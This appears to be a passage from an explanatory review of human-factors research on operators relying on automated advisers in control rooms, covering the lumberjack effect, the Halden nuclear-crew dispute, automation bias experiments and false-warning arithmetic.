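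The averages for group 4 therefore include both people who followed the adviser and people who hardly looked at it. For those who followed it, the improvement in reaction time and any loss of awareness could be larger than the averages.

Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six members of the group. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the adviser's suggestions. One participant, who rated their familiarity with the industry at 4 out of 5, relied on the procedures and failed, then reported more trust in the adviser than a participant who had followed its suggestions. Abbas and colleagues think the first participant believed the advice would have led to a better result. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the case suggests that trust ratings collected afterwards are a poor guide to whether somebody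 used the advice.

Across the group, people whose settings were closer to the recommended values also recovered faster. Abbas and colleagues treat those values as ideal and count any departure from them as error. That is reasonable in a simulator built so that the advice is right, but in a real plant, correctly rejecting bad advice would also count as an error.

Some errors had nothing to do with AI. One participant shut down the plant by accident because the emergency button was the same blue as the button for closing a diagram.

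### Predicting who will fail

Few operators would agree to wear eye-tracking glasses on every shift, so Amazu and colleagues wanted to know whether a plant's ordinary logs could predict who would handle an alarm correctly. They considered reaction and response times, the number of diagrams and procedures that participants opened, and the number of alarms they silenced or acknowledged. Logistic regression turns such measures, x₁ to xₙ, into a probability:

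P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each weight, b, shows how strongly a measure raises or lowers the probability of an error. A stepwise procedure adds the measure that improves the model most, drops any that no longer help, and repeats until nothing changes. The team also used a Bayesian network, which can still produce an estimate when some data are missing.

Some of the measures reportedly do predict the outcome, but one on the list, response time, already contains some information about that outcome. For the heat-recovery fault, the error to be predicted is an overheated reactor, and response time ends just before the temperature spike. A model that used this measure would be detecting a failure already under way, whereas a supervisor would need a warning early enough to send help.

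Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the situation moves between a few states that nobody observes directly. Every second, the model estimates the current state from the plant's readings, the alarms and the participant's actions. For the heat-recovery fault, one of the model's three states occurred only in the runs of people who failed. They reported that the model was 95.8% accurate and that some warnings came well before the failure.

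A model that could detect struggling operators would be valuable, but this one may have been detecting that the reactor was heating up, which control rooms already have temperature alarms for. The researchers also worked out which state meant failure by checking who had failed, so they would need to test the model on new people before anyone could rely on the 95.8% figure.

### What a stronger experiment would add

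The experiment could measure the benefit of good advice, but its biggest omission was a test of whether participants would notice a wrong recommendation. The team built the adviser's models around the same three faults that participants faced, so its advice was mostly right, and following it quickly was nearly always best.

Two of the faults came close, by accident, to testing how participants respond to wrong advice. The adviser briefly misdiagnosed the failed nitrogen supply, and its first recommendation for the heat-recovery fault did not work. The papers do not report how many participants acted on the misdiagnosis or how long they kept trying the recommendation that failed.

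A proper test could make the tank's pressure sensor drift, so that the adviser confidently recommended the wrong nitrogen flow while a second gauge showed the true pressure. Researchers could record how many people noticed and how soon. They could use this fault only once or twice per person, because participants would become suspicious after catching the first error. If 10 of 25 people followed the wrong advice, the true share could plausibly be from about a fifth to three fifths, so the experiment would need many more participants than this study had.

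A new experiment should also include a group that gets an earlier alarm but no advice, to find out how much of the three minutes comes from the warning alone. All groups should get the same awareness questions at the same moments, and the people who score the answers should not know who had the adviser. The order of the faults should vary. In Turin and Dublin the hardest fault always came last, so we can't separate the effect of the alarm flood from the effects of tiredness or practice.

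Above all, the participants should be working operators. They would probably react faster than students even without the adviser, so it would save them less time. They might also be better at spotting a recommendation that made no sense for their plant. But they would use the adviser for months rather than an hour, and after seeing it give good advice a hundred times, they may stop checking that advice against a second gauge.

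## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Operators who routinely leave faults to an AI adviser get less practice at handling faults themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and argued that automation can make the operator's part both more important and more difficult. Later researchers drew from this a testable prediction that the more of the work a system does, the worse people will cope when it fails.

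### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Designers also make errors, and operators have to deal with the results.

In a highly automated plant, the operator mainly watches the automation and takes over if it fails, which requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has not adjusted the nitrogen at the methanol tank by hand for two years may repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect, making it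 hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.

The knowledge needed for diagnosis also fades, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge argues that working knowledge of a plant develops only when someone applies it and sees the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Many operators in the early 1980s had once run their plants by hand, so automated plants were still benefiting from skills that the next generation would have little chance to acquire.

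Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act first and learn what the plant has been doing later.

Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running and have less attention to spare. The argument is that automation makes this harder because it has left them without practice or recent contact with the process.

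According to the research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm system has to do it for them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm system failed and the operators did not notice. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

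Bainbridge's most pessimistic claim is that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so the human monitor has "an impossible task". This goes too far for many faults. An operator cannot recompute the probabilities in the formaldehyde-plant adviser, but can compare its diagnosis with a second pressure gauge. Checking a result is often much easier than reproducing it, if the plant has an independent instrument and the operator has time to read it.

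Bainbridge also predicted that operators who follow a computer's advice would react more slowly than if they could work out the actions themselves. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, people with the adviser reacted much faster. But they were mostly students with an hour's training, and few could have worked out the right actions quickly. Skilled operators might still be slower with advice than without it.

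*Ironies of Automation* reports no original experiment. Its premises are mostly plausible, but we cannot tell from them how much harm to expect or how much automation is needed to cause that harm.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the prediction that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work while the system functions properly, but perform worse when it fails. They compare this to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. Lost situation awareness is supposed to explain the worse performance.

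Three of these researchers had helped to test the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the original publications rarely gave effect sizes, the team ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, and then ranked them again by how well people performed with them. Two systems got the same performance rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

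Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. A pair agrees if people performed better with the more automated system and disagrees if they performed worse. Tau is then:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs that differ in automation rank × pairs that differ in performance rank)

A tau of 1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better only with the most automated one. In two of the three pairs of systems, people do better with the more automated system, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The team averaged the taus across experiments, giving each experiment equal weight.

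| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

Automation clearly helped routine performance, but the evidence that it made failures harder to handle is weaker. In nine experiments, people had to take over after the automation broke down completely. Five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found an improvement. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate, but ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after failure and 0.10 for situation awareness.

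The reported p-value for workload appears to be wrong. The published t-value of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11, twice the reported figure. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change significantly in four.

Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. A plant manager cannot tell from a tau of −0.337 whether operators lose two seconds or ten minutes. A small experiment could also contribute a zero even if automation had done real harm, because differences that are not statistically significant count as ties.

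The awareness result is also weakened because the team combined direct tests, such as SAGAT, with indirect signs of lost awareness, including cases in which people followed the automation's wrong advice. Lost awareness cannot explain why people followed wrong advice if following it is itself counted as lost awareness. Dekker criticised the same circularity in accident reports.

The Idaho experiment, which came a year after the meta-analysis, fits the lumberjack pattern quite well, because automation improved performance on order changes but worsened it on pump faults.

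### From analysis to action

For designers of decision support, the most important result is that the trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments that included both systems that only analyse information and systems that choose an action than in the full set of 18. In these six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. The proposed explanation is that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so an operator who has been choosing the actions would know more about the plant when the automation stops.

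If this is right, data integration should avoid most of the harm as long as the operator still chooses the remedy. For example, software could combine the methanol tank's readings, report that the nitrogen flow is too low for the pump's speed, and name the likely fault.

But the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both tested a fault-finding aid and were run by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team also found the boundary by searching the results for patterns, so it needs testing on new data. The team did not find a degree of automation that brought benefits without any risk.

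The boundary between analysis and recommendation is also easy to cross without noticing. In Cho and Lee's interface, an operator who goes straight from the diagnosis to the procedure makes hardly more of a choice than one who accepts a recommendation. Limiting automation to analysis does not guarantee safety either. FirstEnergy's alarm software never proposed an action, but its failure still misled the operators.

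### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found a significant effect on it. Only one of the four tested people after a complete breakdown, and it found no significant effect either.

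These null results are weak evidence, however. Endsley, who defended the lumberjack effect in 2024, noted that one of the experiments had six participants and another had only three for each degree of automation. Both showed trends in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) analysed a more realistic test, with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, where Skraaning worked, and were originally collected for another purpose.

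Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system in four scenarios. In one scenario they carried out the procedure manually, and in the others the system took over progressively more of it. Each scenario began with about half an hour of routine testing, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves in the pressure relief system. One of these valves failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The crew had to close a separate block valve to solve the problem.

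A disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, then brought the relief system into use. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. The stuck valve and the disturbance varied between scenarios. Some crews never found the solution, and others found it late or had to rediscover it.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how quickly or how well they responded. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators felt they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and reported more difficulty from being out of the loop.

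*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides, gives the sizes of these effects. After allowing for differences between individuals, the degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings, 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings and 30% in awareness. The awareness figure is not comparable with the other two because it comes from a test for a steady upward trend. Calculated in the same way as the others, it would be about 11%. Automation therefore had a larger effect on the operators' complaints than on their apparent gain in awareness. The awareness analysis also appears to treat each operator separately, although members of a crew experienced the same events, so it may overstate the evidence for that gain.

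The slides include two other Halden studies of automation and performance. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the reported statistics suggest there were only about six participants, and these were mostly engineers who did not have to use the procedure system. In the second, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped when systems failed. Experts looked for times when operators had fallen out of the loop, and the expected drop in performance did not appear. That study used high automation throughout, so it could not show whether people would have done better with less.

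### The dispute over the Halden result

Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant had failed while the procedure system worked as designed. A system that helps people manage faults could well help more if it did more, as long as it did not fail itself. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow, because the stuck valve prevented the procedure system from doing its job. Endsley sided mostly with Wickens but agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point.

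The experiment is relevant to working plants, where faulty equipment often causes problems for automation. But a stalled procedure is probably easier to notice than a wrong recommendation presented with confidence. Crews' good performance with the stuck valve is therefore weak evidence that they would catch bad advice.

Another objection concerns the awareness questionnaire, in which operators rated after each scenario how important various plant readings had been. The researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out things they did not know when they needed to.

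Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had been thinking about it all along. This makes the operators' memories more credible, but a rating of importance still doesn't test whether they knew the valve's position. Jamieson and Skraaning also maintain that no measure of awareness is validated well enough for process control. If they are right, we should be as cautious about their finding that awareness improved as about the earlier findings that it declined.

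With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. The differences were still far from significant, with p-values of 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance. They put the power of this analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. That figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the analysis could have missed a smaller one, but it makes a large effect less likely.

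Endsley also suspected that crews learned to expect a stuck valve after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions. This makes it less likely that learning favoured one degree of automation, but crews could still have expected the fault. If they were alert to it in most scenarios, automation had less opportunity to do harm in any condition.

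The two sides also disagree about the operators' own ratings. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight because they addressed out-of-the-loop problems directly. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. Either could be true. A longer experiment would help, since dislike caused by unfamiliarity should fade with use.

Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped when nothing was wrong or test the full trade-off. It could still test whether more automation made a failure harder to handle, which matters more for oversight.

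In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still warned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex workplaces was lacking. Endsley pointed to real accidents as evidence, classing 58% of a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving lost awareness or pilots who were out of the loop. This shows that professionals can lose track of automated systems. But the list contains only flights where something went wrong, so it cannot show that such events become more likely as the degree of automation rises.

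Endsley reasonably regards the lumberjack effect as a tendency, which a few contrary experiments cannot refute. But it has been found mainly in students and may be much weaker in trained crews, the people nuclear designers need to know about.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can reliably rank the automation in a real plant. In a 1998 Halden experiment, experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often automatic devices acted, how long the devices were active and how often operators had to take over from them. Depending on the calculation, they could get almost any classification. The lumberjack effect may still hold where one system clearly does more than another, as in the procedure experiment, but it may not yield a usable prediction for a refinery with hundreds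 of controllers and interlocks.

### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve led to a wider debate about what should count as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad. It proposes three kinds of automation failure and a separate category for human and organisational errors. The examples below apply this scheme to the methanol tank and the 2003 blackout.

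| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A part of the automation breaks down or malfunctions | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| Systemic failure | Connected parts of the system work badly together, or the automation receives wrong data | The adviser calculates correctly from a pressure sensor that has drifted |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides or obscures what the automation is doing | The adviser changes its diagnosis without making the change clear |
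| Human or organisational error | People misunderstand, misuse or wrongly switch off the automation | MISO's analyst forgets to switch the state estimator's trigger back on |

Experiments have mostly used failures from a small part of this range. Skraaning and Jamieson think that researchers rely too much on the sudden, unexplained loss of a function. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found many that used interaction breakdowns but only two that used systemic failures. This is a serious gap for AI advisers because a diagnosis based on a drifting sensor looks like any other, whereas an operator can easily see that a screen has gone dark.

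The idea that people respond differently to different kinds of failure is still a hypothesis. Endsley pointed out that the scheme came with no evidence of such differences. Researchers could test this by giving the same crews an adviser that freezes in one scenario and an adviser with a false pressure reading in another.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that researchers need a single classification and worries about how people might use one after an accident. If investigators file an event under human error, they may examine the operator's training and overlook the company or the regulator. An event can also belong in two categories, as when an operator needs extra training only because the interface is hard to learn. Chiou would let the categories overlap, so that the people responsible for training and for design have to solve the problem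 together. That seems sensible for the blackout, where MISO's analyst forgot the trigger and a better design would have warned everyone that the estimator was off.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes four classes of failure based on how people and automation interact. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed but the result is still unsafe. The practical advantage of this approach is that a designer can improve the display of a sensor conflict before anyone agrees on how to classify it. But a display can only show a conflict that somebody has anticipated, so designers still need to study how automation fails.

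### Skills that fade over years

An experiment that lasts a few hours can show whether people lose track of a process, but not whether their skills fade, because students who have just learned to control a simulated plant have had no time to forget how. Bainbridge's warning is about operators who have hardly touched the controls for years and newcomers who never learned to run the plant without help.

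The Halden result is compatible with much of Bainbridge's argument. Licensed nuclear operators practise regularly in simulators, which is one of the remedies Bainbridge recommends, and this may have protected them from problems that more automation would cause elsewhere. The same degree of automation could have a very different effect at a chemical plant that installed an adviser and cut its training budget.

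Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is too risky or too expensive, they need a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of the control panel are enough to practise recognising faults that show up in steady readings. Faults that only become visible over time, such as a slow sensor drift, require a dynamic simulation.

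Simulators cannot prepare operators for faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

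Some failures should not depend on operators. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge thinks a plant should not be built if no reliable response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable. Operators are most useful for faults that leave several minutes to think, such as falling pressure in the methanol tank, so they should practise handling these.

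The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from ordinary work. This is a problem for a company that bought an AI adviser to save money. An operator who handles two faults a week practises on the job, but one whose adviser fails once every two years may need dozens of simulated faults between failures to stay equally prepared. The number needed would have to be measured.

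More automation may be worth having even if it makes failures harder to handle. Suppose operators without an AI adviser mishandle 10% of faults. With one, they mishandle 1% of faults when its advice is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, they mishandle about 2.2% of faults overall. Assuming all faults are equally serious, the adviser would do more harm than good only if it were right less than about 85% of the time. If its errors were concentrated in the most dangerous faults, it would have to be right much more often.

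These percentages are invented, and the real ones for a working plant cannot be estimated from the experiments in this dispute. The meta-analysis used ranks, so it did not estimate how many more faults people mishandle when the automation fails. The Halden crews dealt with a stuck valve, not wrong advice. To choose a degree of automation based on evidence, a company would need to know how often its own operators, after months of using an adviser, mishandle a fault that the adviser gets wrong.

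## Reliance on advice that may be wrong

In laboratory experiments, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis from software has ranged from about one in twenty to three in four. People who had already seen the software fail did much better. To interpret these results, we need to separate what operators think of the software from what they do with its advice.

### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

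Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the software's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, but people can also rely on a system they don't trust. For example, an operator who distrusts the software may still follow its advice because there is no time to do anything else.

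Operators can err by relying on automation when they should not, which Lee and See call misuse, or by rejecting automation that would have helped, which they call disuse. Operators can also rely on advice only in part, for example by accepting a diagnosis but choosing a different remedy.

Complacency means checking the software less than the situation calls for. It can lead to automation bias, which is the error of following the software's wrong advice or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Complacency causes no error as long as the software is right, and even careful operators can follow wrong advice.

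| Term | What it describes | Example at the methanol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude | The operator believes the adviser usually finds the right fault |
| Reliance | Behaviour | The operator sets the nitrogen flow to 5.6 because the adviser recommends it |
| Complacency | Too little checking | The operator no longer reads the second pressure gauge |
| Automation bias | An error | The operator treats the wrong fault because the adviser named it |

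Automation bias includes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system raised no warning. Suppose the nitrogen flow at the tank declines slowly, in a pattern absent from the early-warning model's training data. The trend is on the screen, but no warning appears and the operator does not look at it. FirstEnergy's operators made this kind of error in 2003 when they assumed the grid was fine because no alarms had sounded. Adding a second person may not help much. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

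In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the adviser identifies a control valve fault and recommends opening the valve by hand, but a gauge on the supply line shows that no nitrogen is arriving. An operator who opens the valve treats the wrong fault and delays the backup supply.

People are poor at predicting whether they will follow wrong advice. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

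### When it is reasonable not to check

Since full checking would use up most of the effort that an adviser saves, some unchecked reliance is sensible, and a simple comparison shows how much. Checking is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and c is the cost of the check.

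Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser is wrong 2% of the time, that a check catches 90% of its errors, and that the two minutes a check takes are worth $10. If the advice is to clean a filter and an unnecessary cleaning costs $300, a check saves $5.40 on average, which is less than the $10 it costs, so the operator should clean the filter without checking. If wrong advice about the methanol tank would lead to a $1 million implosion, a check saves $18,000 on average. The adviser is equally reliable in both cases, so the operator cannot decide whether to check from its reliability alone.

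How easily an operator can spare the time to check advice also changes during a shift. A two-minute check is easy to fit in on a quiet night, but during an alarm flood it takes time away from another problem.

The probability of an error is harder to judge, because an adviser's errors cluster around drifting sensors, modified equipment and faults that its designers did not include. Its 98% record may come from ordinary faults, which makes it weak evidence about an unusual one. Operators therefore have good reason to check when a situation looks unusual, even if the adviser has been right for months. They should also check some routine advice, because otherwise they cannot find out that the error rate has gone up.

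This makes complacency difficult to prove. An operator who checks as often as they should will still miss some errors, so a missed error is not evidence of complacency unless we know how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes such a standard for a simulated flight with one automated task. According to the model, people who used constantly reliable automation divided their attention less well. Unlike in the calculation above, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Researchers who use different standards can therefore disagree about who is complacent.

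### What a warning is worth

Early warnings raise a different problem, because most of them can be false even if the model is accurate. The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any real product. Divide a plant's running time into ten-minute intervals, and suppose that a fault is developing in 1 of every 500. The model detects 95% of these faults. It also gives a false warning in 2% of the intervals without a fault. In 100,000 intervals, we would expect:

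| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 190 | 1,996 | 2,186 |
| No warning | 10 | 97,804 | 97,814 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The probability that a warning is true is:

P(fault | warning) = (0.002 × 0.95) / (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.087

Only about 9% of the warnings are correct because faults are so rare. Even a small error rate across the many healthy intervals produces far more warnings than a high detection rate across the few faulty ones.

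An operator working 12-hour shifts would get about three warnings every two shifts, and a true one about every seven shifts. An operator who dismissed every warning would be right 91% of the time, which would reinforce the habit, but would ignore all 190 faults that the model had found. If each check takes five minutes, the operator spends nearly an hour on checks for every real fault found.

Even if the model caught every fault, the share of warnings that are true would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-warning rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 49%, though a stricter threshold usually means missing more faults. A second gauge can help as much. If it confirms 95% of the real faults and only 5% of the false warnings, its confirmation raises the probability of a fault from 9% to 64%. This works only if the gauge is independent, and its confirmation adds much less if the early-warning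 model already uses its readings.

When there is no warning, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 9,800. Nobody can investigate every quiet interval at those odds, and an operator would work about 139 shifts for each fault the model missed. Telling people to be more vigilant will prevent few of these omissions. The plant needs another way to catch the fault, such as a conventional alarm on a separate sensor.

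The same operator may also use a diagnostic program that is right 98% of the time, because the operator consults it only after something has gone wrong. The operator would learn from experience to ignore the early warnings and accept the diagnoses. Both habits would usually be right, but in the rare cases that matter most, the operator would ignore a true warning or accept a wrong diagnosis.

### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated process

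Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked before they accepted a diagnosis. Participants worked with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Nine kinds of fault could occur, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. Participants had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

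Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. This let the researchers log which readings each person had looked at. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The most complex faults also required two test actions, because two possible causes produced the same readings.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours and returned on a second day for the test. One group of 14 worked without help, and the other three groups had an aid. For one group the aid gave only a diagnosis, for another it also recommended actions, and for the third it gave a diagnosis and carried out a full repair once the participant confirmed. The researchers told these participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

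The test had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then, at the end of the fourth block, a wrong one.

While the aids were right, participants who had one correctly identified nearly 100% of the faults, compared with about 91% in the group without one. They also checked conscientiously, looking at 93.5% of the evidence needed to verify each diagnosis. The exception was the group whose aid carried out the repairs. On the most complex faults, most of that group looked at the readings but tended to skip the test actions.

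When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The number who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids (6, 7 and 5 people). The pooled experiments on degree of automation suggest that failures do more harm when a system does more of the work. In this experiment, however, people followed the wrong diagnosis about as often when the aid only gave a diagnosis as when it fully automated the repair. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

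These are measured examples of the percentages a company would need. The aid raised correct diagnoses by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by about 36 when it was wrong. At those rates, people would diagnose fewer faults correctly with the aid than without it if it was wrong more than about one time in five. This assumes that people would keep using it the same way, which is unlikely if it failed that often.

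Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the readings without taking them in.

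Losing the aid did less harm than being misled by it. In the final block, participants diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs showed any sign of lost skill. That group kept the oxygen within range slightly less well than at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence of lost skill weak.

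### Looking without seeing

The second experiment tested the suspicion directly with 88 engineering students, who used only the most automated aid. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis early on. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. As soon as a student accepted or rejected this last diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown.

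| Earlier experience of a wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total who followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Six of the 11 people who followed the wrong advice had not checked everything they needed. Four had looked at all of it but could not report it correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one person knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and that person could not give a clear reason.

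Four people are too few to show how common this is. But they answered within moments of making the decision, and only 4 of the 77 people who caught the error had similar trouble recalling the readings. The finding matters for any plant that treats click logs as proof that operators checked a diagnosis, because an operator can open the pressure trend and then accept the diagnosis without comparing the two.

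One early failure by the aid did far more to reduce errors than the researchers' warnings. Everybody had been told to check, but the failure still cut the error rate from 20% to 5%. Awareness of automation bias, which the European Union's AI Act seeks to promote, is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. The length of the aid's good record made no significant difference.

A single wrong diagnosis sharply reduced people's trust, and it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. But even as their trust recovered, people who had seen an early failure continued to check 97.4% of the necessary evidence, compared with 92.0% among the others. This supports including deliberate failures in training. It does not show how long the benefit lasts, because the test took about two hours and operators use an adviser for years.

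These rates do not apply directly to a control room. The same kind of aid misled 36% of its users in the first experiment and 20% of comparable users in the second, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of 21% and 75%. All these participants faced an unfamiliar process with no real danger.

### Professionals and other fields

Stein reports that systematic reviews find experts less vulnerable to automation bias than novices, but not immune. In a study cited by Manzey and colleagues, pilots used an aid that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft. Compared with having no aid, they made more correct decisions when its information was accurate and did worse when it was inaccurate, although they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. Inaccurate information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the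 same pattern of gains and losses in an air traffic control task.

In the largest recent experiment, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) evaluated three kinds of AI support for nursing. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

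Each person assessed ten patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition, or both the prediction and the highlights. Everyone could also see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, presumably because the score went below zero, with participants more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. The highlighted data on the screen gave evidence against the wrong predictions, but it had very little influence. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

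A board operator who sees a large red "control valve failure" message above a row of small trends is in a similar position. But most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether experience would have helped. Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it, so they got no feedback from the patient. By contrast, an operator who opens the wrong valve may notice within a minute that the pressure is still falling.

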